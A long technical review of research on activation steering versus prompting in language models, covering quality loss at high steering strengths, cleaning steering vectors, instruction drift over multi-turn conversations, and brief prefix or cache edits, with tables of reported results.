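Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting gives the best overall balance. But in the larger model the prompt raised the behaviour rating by only 0.02, so its harmlessness is weak evidence in its favour. A stronger prompt, or a weaker setting of Auto Steer, would have made a better comparison. The averages also include behaviours such as "professional", which answers to academic questions already show almost perfectly without guidance.

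Auto Steer nevertheless reduces accuracy substantially, by an amount that varies with the behaviour. The 8B model's accuracy was 60.8 per cent when steered towards concision, 32.2 per cent for humour and 24.7 per cent for an "educational" style. The last figure is about what guessing would give on four-option questions. Some of the wrong answers are failures of format, because replies without the required answer tag counted as wrong.

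Coherence is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy directly, because a reply can read well and still give the wrong option. Less coherent replies were more often wrong, but the correlation across individual replies was only about 0.3 in both models.

### Summaries at increasing strength

Increasing a vector's strength well past the point where it stops helping can harm the reply. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) used difference-in-means vectors to change the tone, topic or reading level of summaries. In one test with 250 summaries per setting, a judge model rated simplicity, faithfulness to the source and fluency from 0 to 1.

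| Steering strength | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Faithfulness | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Fluency | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

A strength of 0.5 simplified the summaries as much as any strength did, and otherwise made them almost no worse. At a strength of 2, the summaries were hardly simpler than unguided ones and much worse in every other way.

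As the steering strength increased, the model's summaries first included invented facts that suited the aim, then broke down into repeated words associated with the vector. One news article reported criticism of the airline Finnair over its flights across Ukraine. Steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, Llama-3.2-1B wrote in its summary that people had praised the airline for reassuring its passengers. The invented facts are the more dangerous failure because the summary still looks normal.

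Prompts had a negligible effect on quality, but in small models they also changed the summaries less than steering did. In Llama-3.2-1B, a prompt for optimism moved average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering moved it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. The simplicity test suggests that quality holds up at a strength of 1 but not at 2, though this varies between vectors. If the same holds for sentiment, steering does little harm when its effect is similar to the prompt's, and the damage comes with stronger steering. In larger models the two methods had similar effects, so there was less reason to steer more strongly.

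An operator can also get a large effect at a low steering strength by adding a prompt. In Gemma 3 12B, the combination shifted sentiment by about 0.5 at a strength of 0.5, whereas steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift. Above a strength of 1, the combination damaged some summaries more than steering alone did.

### Why steering damages text

One explanation is that steering pushes activations outside the range that later layers were trained on. The summarisation results fit this, since quality stayed good at low strengths and collapsed at high ones. Braun and colleagues tested a remedy on Gemma 3 4B by not steering tokens whose activations were already further along the vector than the average example of the behaviour. Quality improved, but the steering effect also weakened, so the improvement may simply come from steering less.

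Vitenko's random vectors were as long as the activations but barely changed accuracy, at least when added only at paragraph breaks. This suggests that a vector's direction matters as well as its length, which agrees with Azizi and colleagues' finding that a small part of a vector can lie along directions to which the output is extremely sensitive.

A vector may also contain features unrelated to the aim. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested this by deliberately introducing an unrelated feature. They built a vector for each of ten AxBench concepts from two sets of examples. One set had a natural mix of topics, while about 90 per cent of the other came from a single group of related topics. Each vector was the average activation for the concept minus the average over all concepts.

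With the skewed examples, the average AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The vectors now pointed largely towards the planted topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.849. For comparison, if a vector is (3, 4), where the first entry stands for the concept and the second for the topic, its cosine similarity to the topic is 4/5, or 0.8. Steering with it would move the text more towards the topic than towards the concept. Xenos and colleagues used their knowledge of the topic to remove that component, which would leave (3, 0) in this example, and the score recovered to 0.583.

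In practice nobody knows which unwanted features a vector contains. Their method, CCS, looks for them by comparing concepts. It gives every direction a score,

score = spread of this concept's examples − r × average spread of other concepts' examples

where spread is the mean squared distance from a common centre along that direction, and r sets how heavily to penalise what the concepts share. CCS keeps the highest-scoring directions and removes the rest of the vector. Without any topic labels, it scored 0.543 on the skewed examples, and the similarity to the planted topic fell to 0.071.

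This is good evidence that mixed-in features can ruin a vector, and that removing them helps. But a 90 per cent skew is extreme, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to ordinary vectors. With the natural mix of topics, CCS scored about 0.62 against 0.565, a much smaller gain.

Cleaner vectors can also change how steering compares with prompting. Xenos and colleagues compared the strongest effect each method had on emotions and personality traits while fluency and adherence to the task both stayed above 85 out of 100. CCS beat the prompt in all three models they tested, for example by 89.4 to 76.7 on emotions in Gemma-2-9B, but prompting remained ahead on AxBench. However, the prompt was a single short instruction, while they tuned CCS for each concept.

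The remaining explanation is that steering edits too many tokens. In Bao and colleagues' maths test on Qwen, editing four prompt tokens conveyed the concept as well as editing every token and preserved far more correct answers. They also examined attention in Gemma-2-2B, though only for the request "How can I make a cake?" Under full-sequence steering, several attention heads almost stopped attending to the words of the request and attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text. Prompt-only steering left the attention pattern largely intact. The number of edited tokens is not the only difference between the two methods, however, because Bao and colleagues trained a separate vector for each and found that the vectors point in quite different directions.

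*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar problem in Llama-3.3-70B. One of its methods edits an activation only if it falls on the wrong side of a boundary, such as the one between honest and dishonest text. When the method steered for honesty, neutral tokens also fell on the wrong side, so it edited harmless text, and accuracy on MMLU dropped by 16 points. Steering for compassion with the same method largely preserved the model's abilities. Zhu and Zhu found, across four models and five tasks, that brief edits often preserve more ability than full-sequence steering when their steering effects are comparable.

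### Setting a limit on the damage

An operator can decide in advance how much loss is acceptable and choose the steering strength accordingly. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) did this for seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour and direction, Raj chose the difference-in-means strength that had the largest effect while keeping the loss on three ability tests within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To be cautious, he judged each loss by the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for the change in accuracy. He then tested the same strength on new questions.

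With a loss limit of 1 point, only 37.5 per cent of the settings that steered at all kept their effect and stayed within the limit. The share rose to 72.7 per cent with a limit of 3 points and 76.8 per cent with a limit of 5. The low figure for the strictest limit is partly due to statistical uncertainty. If steering changes 4 per cent of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse, the true loss is zero, but the lower end of the confidence interval is already about −1 point. An operator who wants to guarantee a loss below 1 point needs a much larger test.

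The limit also protects only the abilities the operator measures. Some of Raj's settings passed all three tests, which cover academic knowledge, science and common sense, but still damaged other abilities, which he checked using school maths and the prediction of ordinary text. A health website would need to test its brevity vector on medical questions, because a good general-knowledge score would not show that its short answers about vaccines were still correct.

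## How long does guidance last in a conversation?

A visitor to the health website will probably ask more than one question, and the operator wants the tenth answer to be as brief as the first. In the tests so far, both prompting and steering got worse over ten or twenty turns. Prompted replies often stayed fluent but gradually stopped showing the behaviour. Replies steered with a constant vector mostly kept showing it but often became harder to read.

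### Four arrangements

The operator can keep guiding a conversation in four ways:

- Give the instruction once, in the system prompt or the first message.
- Repeat the instruction in every turn.
- Steer every token and leave the instruction out of the text.
- Repeat the instruction and steer every token.

Chat software normally sends the model the whole conversation, including the system prompt, at every turn. But the system prompt appears only once in the context, before everything the user and the model have written, so it counts as an instruction given once.

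Comparisons of prompting and steering often give the instruction once but steer at every token. The two conditions then differ in both the method of guidance and how often the operator renews it. Repeating the instruction in each turn is a closer match for steering at every token, because both renew the guidance every turn.

### How researchers first measured drift

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. Each copy had its own system prompt. The copy being tested might be told, for example, "Always reply in French", while the copy playing the user might be told to be very happy.

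To score a round, the researchers went back to that point in the finished conversation and replaced the user's message with a fixed probe question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. The tested copy answered, and a short program scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the French instruction, the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French. The probe never became part of the conversation, so testing one round could not affect later rounds.

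Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts, covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember. They had two copies of a model talk to each other, each with its own prompt, and averaged the prompt-following scores over 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts. LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less over eight rounds. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it could only pick up from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted as well.

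They suspected that the model was paying less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grew. For one attention head, the prompt's share of attention is

share = Σ aⱼ over the system prompt's tokens / Σ aⱼ over all tokens

In the attention head of LLaMA2-7B that Li and colleagues plotted, the share of attention going to the prompt stayed roughly level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They call this attention decay. If attention were spread evenly across the context, the share would fall smoothly, even in the middle of a reply. A 40-token prompt would get 10 per cent of the attention in a 400-token context, 8 per cent at 500 tokens and 5 per cent at 800.

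They offer a possible geometric explanation for why the drop comes between replies and not during them. In a simplified model, they prove that the vectors for the tokens a language model writes stay within a narrow cone of directions that the context already covers. Text from another speaker can add new directions and widen the cone.

The evidence that attention decay causes drift is suggestive. Li and colleagues measured drift in the 70-billion-parameter model and attention in the 7-billion one, and they acknowledge that they observed only that the two occur together. Their remedy, split-softmax, requires no training and increases attention to the system prompt's tokens while the model writes. It achieved a better trade-off between stability and general performance than repeating the system prompt before each user message. It also beat classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference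 a prompt makes to the model's predictions. These results fit their explanation, but more attention to an instruction would probably improve compliance whatever caused the drift.

### Drift in newer models

Both of those chatbots are now old, but newer ones drift too. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in conversations between two models. One model played a client with an assigned persona. They asked it about the client's concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation, and then asked the same questions at intervals during it. They converted the answers to vectors and calculated

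drift = 1 − cosine similarity between the first answer and the later one

They then changed only how the software presented the conversation history. The usual format gave the client model a transcript with standard role labels. The new format marked each line as either the model's own or its partner's. This relabelling reduced drift in all three models. The largest improvement, three-quarters of a standard deviation, was for emotions in GPT-4o-mini.

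Some drift between two chatbots may therefore come from a model confusing its own lines with the other chatbot's. This confusion is probably rarer in ordinary use, because people's messages look less like a chatbot's, so tests in which chatbots talk to each other may exaggerate drift. The measure also doesn't separate lapses from sensible changes. For example, an anxious client who has just had good advice should describe her feelings differently.

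Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied where long conversations end up by having models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and converting each reply to a vector. When two copies of the same model debated, the vectors began in a region common to all the models and then moved towards one characteristic of that model, whether or not the copies were told to take opposite sides. When different models debated, each moved towards its partner's region, but not equally. Claude Haiku pulled other models strongly towards its own style, whereas GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

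These vectors describe a whole reply, so they don't show whether a model was still following a particular instruction. They do suggest that a model drifts from an operator's persona in particular directions, toward its own habits and toward the style of whoever it is talking to.

Ko and Geiping also summarise work by Lu and colleagues (2026), who found one such direction inside the model and called it the Assistant Axis. In long conversations, models drift along this axis, away from the assistant persona that their developers trained. The drift was most noticeable when the conversation turned to reflection on the model itself or involved vulnerable users, so the subject of a conversation can matter as well as its length. In principle, an operator with access to activations could track this drift by measuring each activation's position along the axis.

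### Does drift level off?

It would be natural to assume that a model drifts further with every turn. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level instead. They compare the tested model's next-token probabilities, q, with those of GPT-4.1, p, given the same conversation:

D = Σ q · log(q / p)

The sum runs over the possible next tokens, and D is zero if the two models make identical predictions. Dongre and colleagues treat GPT-4.1 as a stand-in for a model that keeps to its goal.

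Their model of drift says that the divergence at the next turn is

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + noise − δₜ

Here g is the systematic change, which may depend on the current divergence, and δ is the effect of any reminder. In the simplest version, g(D) = a + bD with b below zero, so a large divergence tends to shrink. The divergence stops changing on average when D = −a/b.

Suppose a = 6 and b = −0.5, which puts the stable level at 12. A divergence of 4 grows to 8, then 10, then 11, approaching 12. A single reminder with δ = 3 lowers the divergence from 12 to 9, but it then climbs back to 10.5 and 11.25. In this model, only regular reminders lower the long-run level. For example, a reminder with δ = 2 in every turn lowers it from 12 to 8.

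Dongre and colleagues tried reminders at turns 4 and 7 in τ-bench, a set of simulated conversations with shop and airline agents. The tested models played the customers, and each reminder restated the customer's goal. OpenAI's o1 rated how well the tested models' replies fitted the customer's goal and profile, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages below cover all turns.

| Model | Divergence, no reminders | Divergence, reminders | Judge's score, no reminders | Judge's score, reminders |
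|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Reminders reduced the divergence by 6 to 12 per cent and raised the judge's score by about half a point or more. These averages include the turns before the first reminder, so they probably understate the effect of reminders on the turns that followed. Divergence usually fell right after a reminder but sometimes rose again later, as expected under the model of drift.

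Without reminders, the divergence stayed within a narrow range from the early turns to the late ones. This is good evidence against runaway drift over conversations of this length, but it doesn't mean the models kept to their goals. Two different models make different predictions from the first turn, so the stable divergence may mostly reflect that permanent difference. The judge's scores were also stable, but they were mediocre.

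The evidence for a force that pulls drift back is weaker. Dongre and colleagues estimated a and b on another task, in which a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly casual style. A model that gives in to these requests is arguably obeying its user rather than drifting. The conversations had eight turns, and each fit appears to use only the seven changes between turns.

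| Model | b, no reminders | Stable level | b, reminders | Stable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |

We would expect a slope of about −1 if the divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, regardless of its value on the previous turn. If the average is 15, for example, a value of 20 will typically be followed by a fall of 5. The results for the larger model therefore give no sign of gradual recovery. A slope of −2.44 is stranger because it implies growing swings instead of a stable level. A deviation of 1 above the average would become 1.44 below it at the next turn, then 2.07 above it. Dongre and colleagues also write that reminders consistently lowered the level of divergence, but in the larger model it rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

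I would keep the simpler finding that divergence did not build up turn after turn and that reminders helped. An operator would still need to know how much of the behaviour remains once drift levels off, because drift also levels off when an instruction has stopped having any effect.

### Twenty turns with a system prompt or a vector

Xenos and colleagues compared a system prompt with several steering methods, including CCS, their method for cleaning a steering vector, in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. They used five AxBench concepts: textures, pharmaceutical regulation, negative reviews of art, mathematical operations and islands. They ran 30 conversations per method, six for each concept, with replies of up to 300 tokens.

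The first turn was an ordinary request. The other 19 were a fixed series of follow-ups, something like "Can you say more about that?", that could suit any subject but made sense only given the earlier replies. The system prompt was given once and told the model to focus on incorporating the concept "throughout your responses". Xenos and colleagues chose each steering method's settings based on its performance on the first turn.

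A judge model rated concept and fluency from 0 to 2. The table gives the percentage of replies that scored at least 1, averaged separately over the first three and last three turns.

| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| Difference-in-means | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
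| RepE | 30 → 34 | 39 → 6 | 15 → 2 |
| PCA | 9 → 4 | 100 → 100 | 9 → 4 |
| SEA | 2 → 0 | 100 → 98 | 2 → 0 |
| No guidance | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

RepE and PCA steer along the directions in which the example activations vary most. Linear-AcT and SEA transform the activations instead of adding a vector to them.

CCS and the system prompt started out almost equal but got worse in different ways. Nearly every late reply with CCS still contained the concept, but about one in six was no longer fluent. Late replies with the system prompt were all fluent, but more than a quarter had lost the concept. An operator might reasonably prefer the system prompt's failures, since a visitor can still use a clear answer that isn't brief.

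CCS's final lead, 80 per cent against 71, amounts to about eight replies out of 90 per method. A gap that small could easily be chance even if all the replies were independent, and those in the same conversation are related. The scoring may also favour steering. After the first turn, the judge no longer rated whether a reply answered the user, and on AxBench steered replies tend to be less relevant than prompted ones. Even a minimal or awkward mention of the concept is enough for a score of 1.

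The other steering methods did far worse. Difference-in-means had fallen to 10 per cent by the end, mainly because the model got stuck repeating text, and RepE had fallen to 2 per cent. PCA and SEA kept the text fluent but hardly steered it. An operator using an ordinary difference-in-means vector here would have done much better with the one-line system prompt. The advantage that Xenos and colleagues report is therefore specific to CCS.

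### Ten turns, with the instruction once or every time

*DIAL* also tests an instruction that the user repeats. It uses concepts that were new to its steering adapter and joins the ten AxBench requests for each concept into one conversation, keeping every reply in the context. The appendix doesn't name the model, but it is apparently Gemma-2-9B, because the training cost matches the one given for that model elsewhere in the paper.

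The experiment has two versions. In the first, the written prompt appears only in the first user turn, not in a system prompt, while DIAL steers every token at level 2. In the second, the prompt appears in every user turn, either alone or with DIAL.

A third method, DIAL-LoRA, learns from the same training signal but changes the model's weights. It needs a line of text at the start of a reply that names the concept and the level. In the first version only the first reply starts with this line, and in the second every reply does.

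Two judge models rated the replies. The table gives the average concept rating out of 2 and the overall AxBench score at the last turn, with a dash where the text reports no figure.

| Arrangement | Concept, turn 1 | Concept, turn 2 | Concept, turn 10 | Overall, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | 0.16 | – |
| Prompt, once | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| DIAL-LoRA, line given once | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
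| DIAL, every token | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Prompt, every turn | – | – | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| DIAL-LoRA, line in every reply | – | – | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Prompt every turn, DIAL every token | – | – | 1.62 | 1.47 |

When the prompt appeared only once, its effect had practically disappeared by the tenth turn, while DIAL's had fallen by a little more than half.

Repeating the prompt reversed that order. The repeated prompt scored 1.34 overall at turn 10, compared with 0.75 for DIAL. Adding DIAL to the repeated prompt raised the score to 1.47, a smaller gain than repetition had brought. Repeating a fading instruction is therefore worth trying before building a steering system, although each repetition adds tokens to the context.

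The DIAL-LoRA results support the same conclusion. DIAL-LoRA changes the model's weights for the whole conversation, but the concept disappeared from the replies as soon as the activating line was missing. When every reply included that line, DIAL-LoRA scored about as well as the repeated prompt. In this experiment, how often the model gets the instruction seems to matter more than whether the guidance is text or internal to the model.

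The prompt that appeared once lost more than half its effect at the second turn, which is very sudden for attention decay. I suspect its position is part of the reason. A model can reasonably interpret an instruction in the first user message as applying only to that message, especially when the next request is about something else. In the CCS test, the instruction to include the concept throughout the replies was in the system prompt, and most replies still contained the concept after 20 turns. The two tests differ in other ways, including their follow-up requests and scoring, but the ten-turn result is still poor evidence of how quickly a well-written system prompt fades.

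We can't infer much about ordinary use from either test. Most of the concepts were subjects for the model to mention, whereas an operator is more likely to want brevity, a particular tone or a refusal to discuss something. The follow-ups were scripted, so no user complained about an odd answer, changed the rules or became distressed. If Lu and colleagues are right that drift depends on what a conversation is about, neutral follow-ups could miss the worst cases. The models had about 8 or 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow an instruction for longer. The CCS test also had no condition that repeated the prompt, so we don't know whether a constant vector would work better than doing so over 20 turns.

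### Why the same vector can have a different effect later

Steering deteriorates over a conversation even though a full-sequence vector is as strong at turn 20 as at turn 1. Neither experiment traces the cause inside the model, so most of what follows is inference.

DIAL's adapter computes a new edit for every token. It was trained on single replies with no earlier conversation, so activations late in a conversation may be unlike any in its training.

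Good evidence supports this explanation. When *DIAL* trained its adapter with one to four unrelated earlier turns before half of the requests, the adapter's overall score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, about as good as the repeated prompt. The same training did not help DIAL-LoRA, which still lost the concept when its activating line appeared only once.

A constant vector can't adapt badly in this way, but its effect can still change as the conversation does. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, a vector adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a behaviour, and the context determines the starting point. Suppose the vector adds 3. If the log-odds without it are −2 at the first turn, steering raises them to 1, or a probability of 73 per cent. If later requests lower the starting point to −4, the vector still adds 3, but the log-odds reach only −1, or 27 per cent.

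The context can also strengthen the effect of steering. Each steered reply stays in the context as an example of the behaviour for the model to imitate, and the steering alters the cached keys and values of the reply's tokens. At turn 10, nine steered replies influence the model while the software is still adding the vector, so the combined effect may be too strong even though α has not changed.

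This would explain the results of Xenos and colleagues better than fading does. With CCS, difference-in-means and RepE, the share of replies on concept stayed about the same or rose slightly, while fluency fell by 15, 52 and 33 points respectively. Too much steering also makes a single reply less fluent while keeping it on concept. The same explanation fits the repetition loops, since models tend to keep repeating text that is already repeated in their context.

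Xenos and colleagues suggest gradually reducing the steering strength in conversations of more than 20 turns, which would make sense if the effect of steering accumulates. They chose their settings on the first turn, where a vector that is slightly too strong may do no visible harm. An operator would do better to choose the strength by reading replies from late in a conversation.

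## Must an internal edit stay switched on?

A steering vector often doesn't need to act on every token. In several recent experiments, researchers edited the model's internal state only before the reply began, and the reply still showed the intended behaviour. But when prompts ran to about 1,000 tokens, the edit lost much of its effect in two smaller models.

### Two routes to later text

Suppose the health website's software adds its brevity vector to the activations at the last token of "How do vaccines work?" and then stops. The edit can still shorten the answer in two ways. It changes the keys and values the model caches for that token, and later tokens can attend to them. It also changes the first words of the reply. If the reply opens with "In short", the model will probably keep it short, even if the cache no longer holds the edited keys and values.

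An experimenter can measure the cache's effect alone by running the model on the same finished reply with and without the edited states, and the text's effect alone by having an unedited model continue from the opening words of a steered reply. Most experiments on brief edits measure the two effects together.

### How one token can stand in for two

Zhu and Zhu proved that, within one attention head, editing an existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a token to the prompt. Let t be the last token of the request and p an extra prompt token placed after it. Each has an attention weight, a, and a value. The steered model has no token p, but the software adds a vector r to the activation of t. The head's output is the same in both cases if the edited token has

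aₜ′ = aₜ + aₚ and valueₜ′ = (aₜ · valueₜ + aₚ · valueₚ) / (aₜ + aₚ)

For example, suppose t has weight 1 and value 2, and p has weight 3 and value 6. The edited token needs a weight of 4 and a value of 5. If the other tokens have a total weight of 6 and an average value of 10, the head's output is (4 × 5 + 6 × 10) / 10 = 8, the same as with both original tokens.

A single vector r has to get both numbers right. Let h be the activation of the token that is attending, and let the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V turn activations into queries, keys and values. The theorem requires a direction z for which

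W_V z = 0 and (W_Q h) · (W_K z) ≠ 0

Moving t along z changes how much attention it receives but leaves its value alone. If such a direction exists, then some r makes the steered and prompted outputs equal:

r = s(hₚ − hₜ) + cz, with s = aₚ / (aₜ + aₚ)

The first term sets the value. In the example, s is 0.75, so the edit moves t three-quarters of the way towards p. The number c then brings the attention weight to the required total.

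The theorem doesn't make a steered model equivalent to a prompted one, because it holds the query and all the unedited activations fixed. In a running model, an edit at one layer changes the queries, keys and values at later layers. The vector r also depends on the query, which changes from token to token. Zhu and Zhu prove that the same r still works exactly for a set of other queries, and that for queries outside this set, the error is at most proportional to their distance from the set. A layer also has many heads, and there may be no single edit that works for all of them.

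In OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch between attention outputs under prompting and under steering tended to grow with a longer prompt or more steered tokens. Repeating an edit at more positions therefore doesn't necessarily imitate a prompt better.

### Stopping after one token or five

The theorem led to a practical method, Prefix Steering, which Zhu and Zhu published in October 2026. It edits the model's activations at a fixed number of tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt, and then stops. A length of one covers only that token, while a length of five also covers the first four tokens of the reply. The method uses ordinary difference-in-means vectors rather than the ones constructed in the proof, though the two kinds pointed in partly similar directions in OLMo 3 7B.

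In one example, a user asked how to make a synthetic opioid. After an internal edit at the last prompt token alone, the model began its reply with "Sorry" and then refused. The apology could explain most of the edit's lasting effect, since a reply that opens with one usually continues as a refusal.

Zhu and Zhu compared steering lengths of one and five with written instructions and with full steering, which continues to the end of the reply. They used Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models of 7 and 32 billion. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, ending a maths solution with the answer in a typeset box, and ending one with the answer in plain text. For each setting, they chose the layer and strength that had the largest effect while keeping the model's score on an ability test to at least 80 per cent of its unsteered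 score.

The short edits often kept much of the effect of full steering and did less damage to the model's other abilities, though full steering was sometimes more effective. On OLMo 3 7B, edits of length five generally gave more control than edits of length one but preserved less of the model's ability. Gradually reducing the strength, or adjusting it at each token, did not consistently work better than these simple cut-offs.

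Written instructions worked well for positive writing, politeness and boxed answers, while steering was more effective for refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the two answer formats differed because the models already tend to box mathematical answers, and an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that tendency.

The maths tasks are the best test of persistence, because the required format appears only in the last line, after reasoning that could run to thousands of tokens. Zhu and Zhu made the vector from 50 problems, with and without the format instruction, and tested the edit on 400 others. A brief edit at the start still affected the format of the final answer.

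The first line of a solution normally gives no clue to the format of the last, so the opening words can't explain this result in the way "Sorry" could in the refusal example. The cache is therefore a more plausible explanation here. But the edit could also have changed the reasoning and so led to a different ending, and Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments don't distinguish the two explanations.

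The comparison may also be slightly unfair to full steering. Zhu and Zhu tested additive strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of an activation. If full steering is too weak at 0.1 and too strong at 1, its best strength lies between them, in a range they did not test. A brief edit probably works over a wider range of strengths, so these large gaps would affect it less.

A shorter edit can make up for some of its brevity by being stronger. Zhu and Zhu derived an approximate exchange rate for a single attention head:

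strength at one token = strength at many tokens × (total attention weight of the many / attention weight of the one)

If 128 tokens receive equal attention and each is steered at a strength of 0.1, steering just one token would require a strength of 12.8 to match. Of the strengths tested, the predicted one gave the closest match in attention outputs. It isn't necessarily the best strength for an operator, because a perfect imitation of full steering would also reproduce its damage.

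### Training an edit for four prompt tokens

Zhu and Zhu applied existing vectors briefly, while Bao and colleagues trained vectors to work when applied only to the prompt. After testing several arrangements on ten AxBench concepts, Bao and colleagues chose the first two and last two tokens. The table gives each arrangement's best overall score, out of 2.

| Tokens edited | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
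|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt and reply tokens | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| All prompt tokens | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| First four | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Last four | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| First two and last two | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

Editing the whole prompt made the concept strongest in the replies, but they answered the request less well, so the overall score was low. Bao and colleagues suggest that the first few tokens mostly hold chat formatting, which has little effect on later tokens, while the last few strongly affect the reply because they come just before it. If so, splitting the edit between the two ends would be a compromise between control and quality. For Gemma-2-2B, splitting the edit scored only slightly higher than editing the last four tokens alone. Small differences like this mean little, because each score is the best from a search over training settings.

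Training with a range of strengths still leaves the operator to search for the best one for every vector. Bao and colleagues avoid this by training the strength α and the direction v together, so the finished vector comes with its own strength. What the model receives is the product αv, and one training step changes that product by

Δα · v + α · Δv + Δα · Δv

Changing the direction has almost no effect on the edit if α is very small, but even a small change can have a huge effect if α is very large. Bao and colleagues worked out how to keep all three terms at a moderate size as models get wider, with more entries in each activation. For an activation with n entries, the entries of v should start at around 1/√n and α at around √n, and their training steps should scale in the same way. With 2,500 entries, each entry of v would start at about 0.02 and α at about 50.

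An operator still has to search for good training settings, but only once for each layer of a model instead of once for each vector. Joint training also raised the scores of ordinary full-sequence vectors in five of six comparisons. In Qwen2.5-32B, for example, the score for one kind of vector rose from 0.798 to 0.919.

Bao and colleagues' maths prompts are about 1,000 tokens long, so they also test whether an edit to four tokens still works when the prompt is much longer. The next table compares scores on these prompts with AxBench scores for short requests. All the vectors come from joint training on pairs of replies.

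| Model | Full-sequence, short | Full-sequence, long | Prompt-only, short | Prompt-only, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.08 |

On long prompts, prompt-only steering lost about half its score in the smaller Gemma model and about a third in Gemma-2-9B, but almost nothing in Qwen2.5-32B. Full-sequence steering lost between 8 and 15 per cent in all three, so it scored higher than prompt-only steering in the two Gemma models but lower in Qwen.

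Dilution could explain the losses in the Gemma models. Four edited tokens make up 24 per cent of a 17-token prompt but only 0.4 per cent of a 1,000-token one. The dilution should be smaller than those figures suggest, because attention isn't spread evenly and the last two edited tokens stay next to the reply however long the prompt is. Bao and colleagues attribute Qwen's result to its size and ability, but Qwen is again the only large model and comes from a different developer. The long prompts were also all maths problems and covered fewer concepts, so length wasn't the only difference. The test didn't cover long replies or later turns.

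### Changing the cache once

In July 2025, Belitsky and colleagues introduced cache steering, which changes one token's stored keys and values once, after prefill. The model has already used the last prompt token to predict the first word of the reply by then, so editing that token's cached entry would be too late to affect that word. They therefore add a neutral token, such as a line break, which attends to the edited entry before the reply starts.

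The steering vectors were mainly meant to make models reason step by step. They were built from pairs of prompts containing worked examples. One prompt in each pair included reasoning written by GPT-4o, and the other gave only the final answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors increased the average reply from 156 tokens to 297, compared with 175 for the written instruction "Let's think step by step".

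The effect on accuracy was less consistent. Belitsky and colleagues tested six models of up to 8 billion parameters on four reasoning benchmarks. Cache steering beat the unguided model in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, though they describe the improvement as consistent. It beat ordinary activation steering in 19 and the written instruction in 13, so cache steering and prompting were nearly even. The table shows accuracy for two larger models.

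| Model and test | No guidance | Written instruction | Cache steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school science | 83.1% | 85.0% | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 76.3% | 77.6% | 75.8% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, graduate science | 40.4% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, harder maths | 66.2% | 62.7% | 73.6% | 65.0% |

The gain on harder maths is impressive, but adding the written instruction eliminated it. An operator therefore can't assume that the benefits of two kinds of guidance with the same aim will add up.

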